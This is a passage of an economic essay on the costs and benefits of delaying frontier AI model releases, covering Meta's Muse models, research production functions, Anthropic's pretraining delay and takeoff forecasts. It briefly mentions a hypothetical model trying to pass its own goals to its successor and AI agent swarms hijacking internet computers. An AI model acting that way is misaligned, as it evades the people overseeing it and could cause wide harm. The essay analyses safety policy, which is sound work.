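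The products arrived roughly on schedule. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September, and it reached the top of Apple's App Store, according to *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026). Muse Wonder came out about three and a half months after the town hall. The financial benefit is less clear. Meta's revenue grew by 28% in the second quarter and 26% in the third, when the company spent $2.12 billion more cash than its operations brought in (Meta, 2026). But the third quarter ended on 30 September, so it included only a few weeks of the Muse assistant and none of Muse Wonder.

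### Did the investment shorten the gap?

Meta's spending probably did improve its models, though by less than the jump from 18 to 52 points suggests. Llama 4 Maverick answered immediately, while Muse Spark was Meta's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering. Rivals already had such models, so some of the jump came from adopting a known technique, which Meta might have done without buying half of Scale AI.

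The rest looks like the work of the new team. Meta says Muse Spark matches Maverick's abilities with less than a tenth of the computing power. If that is right, much of the improvement came from better methods, which Meta had hired people to find. Computing power seems to have mattered more for Muse Wonder, which Meta trained at Prometheus, a data centre that uses about a gigawatt of electricity. Zuckerberg credited a large amount of computing and investment, along with rigorous scientific work. Nobody has separated the effects of computing power and better methods, and Meta has not published enough for outsiders to try.

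Independent tests make the overall improvement credible despite the Llama 4 affair. Vals, another testing firm, ranked Muse Wonder first on its cybersecurity tests. Bill Nguyen, an entrepreneur who spoke to Forlini, said Meta had caught up much faster than expected.

But most of the measured progress since April came after Muse Spark's release. On the version of the index in use in August, the original Muse Spark scored 43 and Muse Spark 1.2 scored 54, according to OODA Loop's *Muse Spark 1.2*. Meta gained those 11 points in four months while customers were using its models. The long rebuild was probably necessary because Llama 4 was so far behind, but it is much less clear that the few weeks' delay in March was necessary.

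### Spending and delay at the same time

Meta spent enormous sums while its models were late, but that doesn't show that the delays funded the investment or that Meta postponed its models in order to invest.

Before anyone reported the Avocado delay, Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion on capital expenditure in 2026. At the middle of that range, it would spend about $340 million a day, or nearly $10 billion in four weeks, whether or not it released a model. By July Meta had raised the range to $130 billion to $145 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Meta feels the AI squeeze in Q2*, and in October it narrowed the range to $135 billion to $145 billion. The top of the range is about twice what Meta spent in 2025.

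Postponing Avocado could not have supplied much of this money. Most of Meta's revenue comes from advertising, and its long-term debt rose from $58.74 billion to $83.66 billion in a year. Bloomberg's *Meta Tells Staff It Will Cut 10% of Jobs* (2026) reports that the company also cut about 8,000 jobs and left 6,000 open positions unfilled, partly to offset its AI spending. A delay can free some chips that would otherwise be used to answer users' questions, but Meta still has to pay for them.

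Meta can also use the data centres for the AI that chooses which advertisements and posts its users see, so it might have made much of the investment even if Avocado had been excellent and on time.

The failure of Llama 4 led Meta to invest more and made it reluctant to release another disappointing model, so the spending and the delays would have occurred together even if neither caused the other. Showing that a delay freed resources for an investment would require evidence that Meta moved particular people or chips from the postponed model to other work, and that it could not have done so without the delay. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 staff to security and alignment is roughly this kind of evidence, but nothing similar has been reported about Avocado.

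### When it makes sense to wait for quality

A delay for quality is justified if a specific investment will close a measured gap before rivals move further ahead. Behemoth seems to fail this test because its engineers had no clear way to improve it. Avocado came closer because Meta had measured the gap and had a remedy in more post-training, but the gap in coding remained in April. The rebuild after Llama 4 passes more easily, though partly in hindsight, because nobody could have been sure in the summer of 2025 that expensive recruits who had never worked together would produce a good model within a year.

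Developers can easily underestimate how long it takes to close a gap, because they tend to aim at the rival's current score. Suppose a developer trails the leading rival by *G* points and gains *a* points per month while the rival gains *b*. The developer reaches the rival's current score in *G*/*a* months, but it needs *G*/(*a* − *b*) months to catch up, and it never catches up if *b* is at least as large as *a*.

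Meta's summer releases give rough values. Between 9 July and 2 September its score rose from 53 to 61, about 4.4 points a month, while the best rival's rose from 62 to 66, about 2.2 a month. If Meta had held back Muse Spark 1.1 in July until it could match the leader, it would have expected to wait two months to gain the nine points it was behind. Because the leader was also improving, it would have needed about four. A stronger version of Muse Spark 1.3, available only to selected partners, did reach the leader's July score of 62 in early September, but by then the best rival had 66.

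These rates will not stay constant, and rankings can change quickly even among the strongest companies. In August, Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google had fallen behind again, after some observers had feared it was pulling away from everyone else. Siegler suspected that the causes were internal politics, a lack of focus and attention to other kinds of AI. Ten weeks later Google had the top model. In September, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had a model level with Muse Spark 1.3. Meta therefore had to keep pace with several companies, any of which could take the lead while it waited.

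A developer may not need to close the gap. Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task in Artificial Analysis's tests, while the OpenAI and xAI models with the same score cost about $0.95. The Muse assistant became the most downloaded app in September, before Meta had Muse Wonder to put in it. Meta can promote an assistant to the 3.64 billion people who use its apps every day, so it can release a model that is a few points behind and still reach many users. A smaller developer that sells mainly to programmers has more reason to wait.

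## What the extra time buys

The estimate that Meta needed about four months to catch up was based on a fixed rate of progress. That rate depends on how many people and chips a developer puts into research, and delaying a model can change both.

### How people and chips become results

Economists describe relationships like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. AI research has two main inputs. One is labour, meaning researchers and engineers and, increasingly, AI agents that do some of their work. The other is experiment compute, the computing power that runs trial versions of models to find out which ideas work. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses one of the simplest production functions, the Cobb-Douglas function, with AI researchers and computing resources as its inputs. With an extra term for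 diminishing returns, it looks like this:

*g* = *E*ᵃ × *L*¹⁻ᵃ ÷ *S*ᵝ

Here *g* is the percentage rate at which a developer's software improves, so that the same chips yield more capability. *E* is experiment compute, *L* is labour and *S* is the level the software has already reached. The exponent *a* lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much experiment compute matters compared with labour.

Suppose *a* is one half. Doubling the staff without adding chips then makes progress 41% faster, and doubling both makes it twice as fast. Moving a tenth of the staff to other work slows progress by only about 5%. Real teams probably gain less than this as they grow, because people duplicate each other's work.

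The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, a developer whose software has become twice as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving it at the same percentage rate. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that, of the assumptions it tested, these diminishing returns and the speed at which AI takes over research tasks had the largest effects on its predicted date.

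Hardware has diminishing returns too. Each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

### Can people replace chips?

The Cobb-Douglas function assumes that extra staff can partly make up for missing chips, and vice versa. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. The Cobb-Douglas function has an elasticity of 1. Above 1, the inputs replace each other easily, while below 1 the scarcer input increasingly limits output.

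The differences become large when one input grows much faster than the other. Suppose a developer gives people and chips equal weight, keeps its chips fixed and increases its labour tenfold, perhaps by running many AI agents on rented machines. Its research output rises to 4.6 times its original level if the elasticity is 2.58, 3.2 times if it is 1, and 1.8 times if it is 0.5. At 0.5, no amount of labour could more than double output.

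*Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumed an elasticity of 1, but noted that if computing power replaced scientists less easily, it might be worth investing more in scientists. Later work has not settled the number. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) produced two conflicting estimates. If the input is research computing power of any kind, the estimate is 2.58, so people and chips replace each other easily. If the input is experiments close to the size of the largest models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no sense in this model, but the margin of error easily includes zero, which would mean researchers can do almost nothing without enough large experiments.

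Both results rest on the fact that wages have been a shrinking share of developers' spending. Computing power has become cheaper, so a company that spends a growing share on it seems to be replacing people with chips. But a single large experiment has become more expensive as models have grown, and a company that spends a growing share on something whose price is rising probably cannot do without it.

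How much researchers can achieve without a lot of computing power depends on how much they can learn about large models from small experiments. They can often learn enough, but some problems appear only at full size. It seems safer for a developer planning a delay to assume that the research needs both people and chips. A company that moves 100 engineers to alignment research but gives them no computing power may get little for it.

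AI agents complicate this because they do the work of staff but run on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI taking over a growing share of research tasks, each of which is hard to do without the others. It leaves out experiments but acknowledges that they could become the bottleneck. Speeding up one task also raises overall productivity by less than the speedup itself. In METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output*, researchers who produce eight times as much code with AI become about 2.8 times as productive overall, because they still have other work to do. That figure hardly changes with the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work.

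### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI found that OpenAI used most of its computing power in 2024 for experiments, rather than for serving customers or for the final training runs that produce released models. It estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on computing for research and development. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on inference, according to press reports that Epoch AI collected.

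Epoch AI found in March 2026 that, like OpenAI, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai used a small part of their research computing for final training runs. At MiniMax, excluding its Hailuo models, these runs took about 12% of research computing, with a plausible range of 6% to 24%.

Serving customers has since taken a larger share of OpenAI's computing. Epoch AI roughly estimates that inference cost the company $4 billion from August to December 2025, while GPT-5 was its flagship, or about $800 million a month. OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for 2025 was about $9 billion, or $750 million a month, nearly as much. Both have presumably grown a lot, because OpenAI committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

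These proportions limit what a developer gains by postponing a training run. A run lasts only part of the year, so while it is going it takes a larger share of the chips than the annual figure implies. Suppose a developer postpones a run that would have used a quarter of its research computing, and gives those chips to other experiments for six weeks. Experiment compute rises by a third. If staff stays the same and *a* is one half, the formula above implies that research goes about 15% faster, equivalent to six or seven extra days of work. If people and chips work only in fixed proportions, the developer gains nothing.

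The same chips can do far more for a small programme than for a large one. If safety research had 5% of the research computing before the delay and receives the whole quarter that the delay frees, its computing grows sixfold. The same safety staff could then do about two and a half times as much work, and six times the staff might do up to six times as much. A delay can therefore greatly increase a developer's safety research while hardly changing its research as a whole, as long as safety research started small and the people running it have experiments ready.

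AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) lists safety research and serving customers as the two main uses for computing power freed by a slowdown, and either can begin immediately.

### What can arrive within six weeks

A six-week delay is too short for new data centres to help. According to Epoch AI, buying chips alone takes about half a year. Its best guess is that every tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the start of a project and a finished product. Chips that arrive during the delay would have arrived anyway, because the developer ordered them long before. Money it commits during the delay pays for the models after next.

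Renting is quicker if another company has working machines to spare. SpaceX, for instance, now rents some of its data-centre capacity to companies including Anthropic and Google. But rented machines may not meet the security standard that caused the delay, and upgrading them also takes time.

New staff also take time to become productive. A researcher who accepts an offer on the first day of the delay may have to serve a notice period, then get access to restricted systems and learn an unfamiliar codebase. The people best placed to teach newcomers are already doing the urgent work, so hiring can easily slow a team down at first. Meta's expensive recruits of summer 2025 released their first model the following April.

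Reassigned staff already have most of the access and knowledge that a newcomer lacks. Anthropic's transfers came mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, according to Mynavi News. Someone who has run training jobs on a cluster already has a pass and a login, and probably some concerns about the cluster, so they can start on security almost immediately. Alignment research is a bigger change, and an engineer who has spent years making chips run faster may need months to become good at it. On 30 November Anthropic was still moving the second and larger group, so some of those people will have only a few weeks in their new jobs before January.

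A lab can reassign freed chips even faster than people, unless the new work needs an environment that does not exist yet. OpenAI had this problem in August, when computing jobs had to wait for capacity in its new secure systems.

So a six-week delay adds almost no new capacity, but a developer can use it to redirect existing capacity. A developer that wants results by the end of the delay should decide before it starts which people and resources to reassign.

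### How much later does dangerous AI arrive?

The day after Amodei's essay, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* how long Anthropic's measures would delay dangerous capabilities. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The estimates come from the group's model, which it introduced in its present form in *AI Futures Model* (2025) and has revised since.

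The model elaborates on the formula above and adds a feedback loop. Labour and experiment compute produce research effort, which improves software with diminishing returns. Better software and more training compute make AI more capable, so it does more of the research. Forecasters call the period when this loop sharply speeds up progress "takeoff".

Lifland used two milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) fully automates AI research and is as good at it as the best humans. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table gives the median delays.

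| Measure | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining starts six weeks later, once | 2 to 3 days (one figure for "dangerous capabilities") | |
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic is trying out the 14-day period, and Amodei wants the period of 60 to 90 days written into law. Lifland assumed that the longer period began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement to a model, and called this assumption generous. Anthropic's trial covers only models that advance the frontier, and the company has not promised to continue it throughout takeoff, so its 14 days could have a much smaller effect than the table shows.

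These are medians of wide distributions, and the forecasts behind them have changed a lot. The December 2025 version of the model predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. By August 2026, the members' median dates for full automation ranged from 2027 to 2030. In November, the group shortened its timelines again after METR's report on Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, welcomed the change of direction but, unlike the group, put the chance of a SAR in 2027 below 50%.

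A delay can be estimated in days even when the arrival date is uncertain by years. The delay is the difference between two versions of the same forecast, one with the measure and one without, so an error that shifts both equally cancels out. An error about the speed of progress still affects the estimate. If AI improves slowly, a model from two weeks ago is nearly as good as the newest one, and little is lost by waiting. If it improves very fast, the same two weeks matter much more. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage of waiting periods, since they slow progress most in the cases where fast progress is most dangerous.

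### Why six weeks shrinks to two or three days

Lifland estimates that a delay to pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only about 5% to 7% as much. The main reason is that Anthropic's staff keep testing new methods in the meantime, with help from the models they already have, and a pretraining run that starts in January can use everything they have learned since November. The postponed run should therefore produce a better model than the November run would have.

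Forecasters knew about this effect before anyone applied it to Anthropic. *Empirical Evidence Against “The Longest Training Run”* explains that a developer that wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline may benefit from starting training later, because its methods and budget both improve while it waits. Starting too late leaves too little time to train, but these improvements make up for some of the lost time.

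How much a developer gains from a delay depends on what drives AI progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that better algorithms come from compute used for experiments. In its model, halving the growth of computing power for both experiments and training also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that the assumption is contestable. If it is roughly right, a developer that postpones one large training run but keeps experimenting preserves its main source of new algorithms.

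A waiting period slows the feedback loop because, during takeoff, the newest model is the company's best researcher, and a 14-day rule limits capability research to models at least 14 days old. Research then goes at about the pace it could have reached two weeks earlier, so the first milestone arrives about two weeks late. After that the delay grows, probably because slower research also makes each later model late, and the company then has to wait to use that model too. Engineers can still use the previous model during each wait, so they lose only the difference between it and the newest one, which is why the rule adds less than two weeks per model.

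Lifland thinks the figure of two to three days is slightly too low. A likely reason is that the model treats progress as one continuous training run, in which training compute builds up smoothly and better software begins to raise capability as soon as researchers find it. Real developers train models in generations. They can add some improvements to an existing model through more reinforcement learning, but others, such as a new architecture (the basic design of the network), have to wait for a new pretraining run.

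Amodei seems to foresee a larger loss, since he expects smaller experiments to recover only part of the lost time. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's next model, which could be several weeks late even if dangerous capabilities arrive only a few days late. But the two judgements differ enough that Lifland's figure should be treated as a rough guide. Even if it is five times too low, the six-week postponement gains only 10 to 15 days.

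### Time gained and safety gained

The AI Futures estimates measure time. They would be much the same if Anthropic's reassigned engineers spent the six weeks on holiday.

In August the AI Futures Project called the pace of progress an imperfect proxy for what matters, which is risk. Its example is a company that catches its model trying to pass its own goals on to the next model. Slowing down would probably help, but the company mainly needs to stop using that model until it has a remedy. IFP, a policy research group, includes how the time is used in its definition of pacing: once automated AI research crosses a danger threshold, developers should have incentives to move people and computing power from the risky work to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI.

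By that standard, Anthropic's postponement could be worth much more than two or three days if, for example, its restricted clusters prevent a theft of the next model's weights. But a developer could also waste five months gained from a long waiting period.

The timing of a delay also matters. Most forecasters at the AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, when each month carries more risk and more capable AI can help with alignment research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof points out that a pause that ends before this critical period may add no time within it, and could even leave less. Anthropic's delay comes early, so it is mostly valuable for work that will still be useful later, such as secure clusters and cleaner training data. Lifland sees the 14-day trial partly as practice, and a company that has already run a short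 waiting period should find a longer one easier to introduce.

How much anyone can improve safety in six weeks depends on the problem. A hundred more engineers can do a lot to secure a cluster before January, but alignment is harder. Lifland doubts that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, and he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If he is right, six weeks of alignment work is a small part of what is needed, however many people Anthropic assigns to it.

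## What a delay costs, and when waiting pays

A developer that delays a model may lose sales, customers, staff and part of its lead. It may also pay for idle computers, and people who would have used the model get its benefits later. Anthropic published its accounts in autumn 2026, before it sold shares to the public, so outsiders can roughly estimate several of these losses.

### Lost sales

Anthropic's revenue was $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). At the third-quarter rate, it takes in about $8.5 billion in six weeks. A six-week delay puts only a small part of this at risk, because the existing models stay on sale and the company loses only the extra revenue the new model would have brought in. If the new model would have raised revenue by 10%, the delay would cost about $850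 million in sales, and less than that in profit. When the developer delays pretraining, the loss comes months later.

Customers move to new models quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Many of those customers would have used older Claude models if Anthropic had released nothing new, but a model does not bring in much revenue for long.

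Prices also fall while a developer waits. Yeni Şafak cites Morningstar data showing that the price of AI text processing fell by 97% between the end of 2024 and October 2026. At a steady rate, that is about 15% a month, so prices would be about a fifth lower by the time a model came out six weeks late. The best models probably lose value more slowly than this average. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September.

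Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, from about 145% in the quarter before, which may show what falling behind costs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when Claude models were weaker than their rivals in practical use. But Anthropic also had more demand than its computers could serve, so it bought $5 billion of expensive short-term capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026). A company short of computing capacity loses fewer sales by delaying a model, because it would have struggled to serve many more customers anyway.

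### A shorter lead

CoinGape's *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model* (2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier developers are "rarely more than a few months apart" and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American developer, a quarter of a six-month lead over Chinese developers, and an eighth of a 12-month one. Mathur describes the Chinese gap as "generally" 6 to 12 months, but Amodei gave that range as about the most it usually reaches. The typical gap is therefore smaller, and six weeks is a larger share of it.

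The lead at the top can be even shorter. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on Artificial Analysis's index by 28 October. That lead lasted about five weeks, less than Anthropic's delay. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a note for investors, put the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months, which looks too long for the second half of the year.

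Rivals did not slow down to match Anthropic. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reported that Chinese developers released 16 models in one month while Amodei was calling for a slower pace. Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus that its safety work "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that accept no such limits, according to Yeni Şafak.

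Still, six weeks on the calendar need not cost six weeks of lead, because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue in the meantime.

### Customers and staff

Large customers change suppliers more slowly than benchmark rankings change. Companies have built Claude Code into the systems they use to test and release software and to comply with regulations, and PitchBook expects the resulting switching costs to outlast any lead on benchmarks. Financial Express reports that more than half of the customers that spend at least $100,000 a year with Anthropic use both its developer platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, which makes leaving harder. But a customer can keep its contract and still send new work to a rival, and Anthropic would miss out on that revenue because it mostly charges by use. About 250 customers each brought in at least $10 million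 over the past year, so it would matter if even a few of them did this.

A delay could make it harder or easier to keep and recruit staff. Anthropic lists the loss of key employees among its risks, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, and a researcher who joined to train the largest models may not want to spend the winter securing a cluster. But Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice they had heard about. This is plausible because Anthropic competes for people who often worry about AI, though Amodei has an interest in believing it. The latest transfer involves 100 or more employees, only about 2% of Anthropic's staff of 5,300, but some are senior and would be hard to replace.

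### Idle hardware

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. About $70 billion is due within 12 months, or nearly $9 billion in an average six weeks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), it expects to pay SpaceX alone about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity, probably in December 2026. December falls in the middle of the pretraining delay.

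Anthropic has to pay most of these bills whether or not it trains a new model, so they don't measure the cost of waiting. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, worth about $252 billion together, apply "regardless of actual usage" (the Wall Street Journal, quoted by Zvi). The delay costs only the value of what the chips would have produced, minus the value of what they produce instead. Since Anthropic was short of capacity, it can use many of the chips to serve customers or run experiments. Chips sit idle mainly when their cluster is not yet secure enough to use.

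Fixed costs make a delay riskier. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, so slower growth could leave it short of cash while its costs stay the same, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and can easily survive a six-week delay. A smaller developer with similar contracts and little cash might not be able to wait, even if waiting were worth it.

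### Benefits that arrive later

A delay also harms people outside the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that first called for a slowdown, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease only a few years before researchers found a cure. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

The harm depends on how long the delay postpones the eventual benefit. If a cure that would save 1,000 lives a week came six weeks late, 6,000 people would die who could have lived. If it came two or three days late, which is Lifland's estimate of how far Anthropic's postponement sets back dangerous capabilities, the number would be roughly 300 to 400. That is still a serious loss, and it would not appear in the developer's accounts.

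### A break-even rule

A simple formula can combine the commercial costs. Suppose a finished model would earn a profit of *g* a month until a fixed date *T* months from now, when a better model supersedes it. If the developer waits *d* months, it loses that much selling time, but it can use the wait to improve the model, which multiplies the monthly profit by *q*(*d*). With no delay, *q* is 1. Let *p*(*d*) be the chance that a rival takes the market first, and *S* the profit the developer loses if that happens. The value of releasing the model after *d* months is then:

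*V*(*d*) = *g* × *q*(*d*) × (*T* − *d*) − *p*(*d*) × *S*

Without the rival, waiting pays if *q*(*d*) is greater than *T*/(*T* − *d*). If the model has six months until something better replaces it, a six-week delay (about 1.5 months) leaves 4.5 months, so the delay must raise monthly profit by a third (6/4.5 ≈ 1.33). If the model has 12 months, the required rise is about 14%. The table gives the required rise for other cases.

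| Months until superseded | Two-week delay | Six-week delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 100% | Never pays |
| 6 | 9% | 33% | 100% |
| 12 | 4% | 14% | 33% |
| 24 | 2% | 7% | 14% |

Anthropic's revenue figures suggest that its models are closer to the six-month row than to the 12-month row. However, Anthropic's own newer models replaced many of the old ones, and a developer can postpone its next release, so the replacement date is fixed only when a rival sets it. Open-weight models can bring that date forward and also reduce *g*.

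The required rise is in profit, which may have little to do with test scores. A small improvement might raise profit by a third if it takes the model past its main rival, while a larger one might add almost nothing if it leaves the model in fourth place. The developer should also compare the improved model with what rivals will be selling when it launches.

Profit growth can lower or raise the 33% requirement for a six-month delay, depending on its cause. Suppose monthly profit grows 47% a quarter, as Anthropic's revenue recently did. If profit grows because the whole market is expanding, the developer loses the earliest and least profitable months, and the requirement falls to about 22%. If it grows because customers need time to adopt each new model, the developer loses the most profitable months at the end, and the requirement rises to about 48%. Both effects probably occur in AI.

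The risk of losing the market to a rival makes waiting harder to justify. Only the *increase* in *p* from waiting counts, because a rival might take the market even if the developer does not wait. If a six-week delay raises *p* by 20 percentage points, and losing the market would cost three months' profit, the expected loss is 0.6 months' profit. This raises the required improvement from 33% to 47% with a six-month window, and from 14% to 20% with a 12-month one.

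Delay costs a developer less if it already sells a good model. If the old model earns 60% of what the new one would, each month of delay costs only the other 40%, and the improvement needed to justify the delay shrinks in the same proportion. Without the rival, it falls from 33% to about 13% for a six-month window. Anthropic and OpenAI are in roughly this position, but a new company with nothing to sell loses everything the model would have earned during the delay.

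When pretraining is delayed, *d* should be the number of months by which the finished product is late, not the length of the pretraining delay. If Anthropic's experiments make up two of the six weeks, the product comes out one month late, and the six-month requirement is 20% even without counting revenue from older models.

### What manufacturers learned about launching late

Cohen, Eliashberg and Ho (1996), in *New Product Development*, modeled this trade-off more fully for software, computers and consumer electronics. They also assumed a fixed window after which the new product has no value. The company in their model gains market share by improving its product. During development, it pays its engineers and continues to sell its old product.

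A longer window justifies a later launch, though not in proportion. In one example, the best launch date is 3.7 months into a 10-month window and 2.1 months into a five-month one. The company in this example starts with no product, so it needs a long time to make one worth buying. A developer with a finished model should usually launch much sooner. Cohen and colleagues also found that a strong existing product justifies waiting longer, which is the effect of the 60% in the example above. A company gains most from extra development when its rivals are moderately strong. It can beat very weak rivals without the improvement, and against very strong ones the improvement may not win enough customers.

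In a McKinsey study, companies lost an average of 33% of after-tax profit when they shipped products six months late, but only 3.5% when they overspent their development budgets by half. Under the break-even rule, a six-month delay loses a third of the profit if the window is 18 months. AI models seem to have much shorter windows, so the same delay would cost them a larger share of their profit.

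Launching too early can also be expensive. General Electric had to recall and repair more than a million refrigerators after launching a new compressor that failed in people's homes. Apple made the opposite mistake in the early 1980s, when its Lisa and Macintosh project attempted large advances in both the product and its manufacturing, and ran several quarters late. AI companies can repair their products more easily than General Electric could. Meta, for example, improved Muse Spark three times in one summer without a recall. This favours releasing a model with ordinary defects and fixing them later, as long as they are not dangerous.

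Cohen and colleagues assume that the rival's product never improves. Their launch dates would probably be too late in the AI market, where the leading model changes within weeks.

### When uncertainty is a reason to wait

The break-even rule assumes the quality gain is known, but a developer seldom knows how good or safe its model will be after six more weeks. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1986) showed that such uncertainty can itself justify delaying an investment that a company cannot undo. A company that waits can still invest if prospects improve, and it can walk away if they get worse. Under reasonable assumptions, it should therefore wait until the benefits are twice the cost, instead of investing as soon as they exceed the cost, as is usually advised.

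In their 1982 working paper, McDonald and Siegel give an example with a 2% interest rate and a project whose value doesn't grow on average but varies with a standard deviation of about 14% a year. If the project's value only equals its cost, starting today gains nothing, but the right to start later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost. By their formula, investing is justified only once the value is at least twice the cost.

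They also considered the risk that the project suddenly becomes worthless, which has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If this happens once every two years on average, the threshold in the example falls to about 1.15 times the cost. One of their cases is an "unprotected innovator", a company whose product others can copy after a while and may make useless at any time. An AI developer fits this description quite well. Its prospects are very uncertain, which favours waiting, but its opportunity may not last.

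Waiting is valuable in this theory because the company cannot reverse the investment. A developer can withdraw a model that it runs on its own servers, so it has less reason to wait for every commercial doubt to clear up. But it cannot recall published weights or undo a theft or a serious accident. The wait must also produce information that could change the decision, so tests are not a reason to wait if the developer would release the model whatever they found. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.1 Astra led the company to cancel the release.

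### Adding the harm that a delay prevents

The formula so far includes only the developer's profit. To judge a delay from society's point of view, we must add the expected harm it prevents, which is the reduction in the chance of an accident multiplied by the damage an accident would cause.

Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, "potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage". He gives no probability for this, so the following numbers are only illustrative.

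A model earns $1 billion a month and has six months before something better replaces it. A six-week delay would raise monthly profit by 10% but add an expected $0.6 billion in losses to rivals, as before. Leaving out the losses to rivals expected either way, releasing now is worth $6 billion and waiting is worth $4.35 billion. Waiting would cost the developer $1.65 billion, so on commercial grounds it should release the model now.

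If the delay also reduces the chance of a $300 billion accident by one percentage point, the expected harm avoided is $3 billion, and waiting is better by $1.35 billion. A reduction of 0.55 percentage points would break even. Nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of an event that has never happened, so people can honestly disagree about its size or choose an estimate that suits their interests.

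The developer would probably decide differently if it counted only its own gains and losses. If it expected to bear a tenth of the damage through lawsuits and lost customers, the same one-point reduction in risk would save it $0.3 billion, and waiting would still lose it $1.35 billion overall. The delay would have to reduce the risk by 5.5 points for the company to break even. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth, so beyond some point a larger disaster costs them nothing more.

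Anthropic does account for part of the harm an accident could cause. It warned investors that a serious accident with *any* company's frontier model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring strict regulation, Boston 25 News reports. One developer's caution therefore also protects its rivals, who give up nothing for it. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu calls the risk that capability will outpace safety "a governance issue with potentially societal consequences".

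The delayed benefits to users have to be subtracted from the harm avoided, because the developer's accounts omit part of those benefits too. Only harm that the delay prevents counts, so the harm avoided is close to zero if the accident merely happens six weeks later or another company's model causes it anyway.

### When rivals make the same calculation

The chance that a rival takes the market during a delay depends partly on whether the rival also waits. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models two companies that are each deciding when to adopt a new technology. If going first is very profitable, each company tries to move just before the other, and adoption gets earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. If going first gains little, both companies can wait and adopt the technology late.

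A five-week lead may not be worth much, so developers might be able to wait together more easily than the usual talk of a race suggests. However, the result about equal profits is for two companies, and Fudenberg and Tirole found that it does not hold in general for larger groups. At least five developers had models near the frontier in autumn 2026. High uncertainty can also lead rivals to wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) cites an earlier comparison of such rivals to marathon runners who keep pace with one another and delay the sprint until the course ahead is clear.

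Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled a race in which developers also choose how safe to be. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out their model. Safety slows a developer down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If one developer has a capability of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.6 and takes no precautions, the stronger one can choose a safety level of just under 0.2 and still win. In this model, a developer can therefore take precautions and beat a rival that takes none only if it has a lead in capability.

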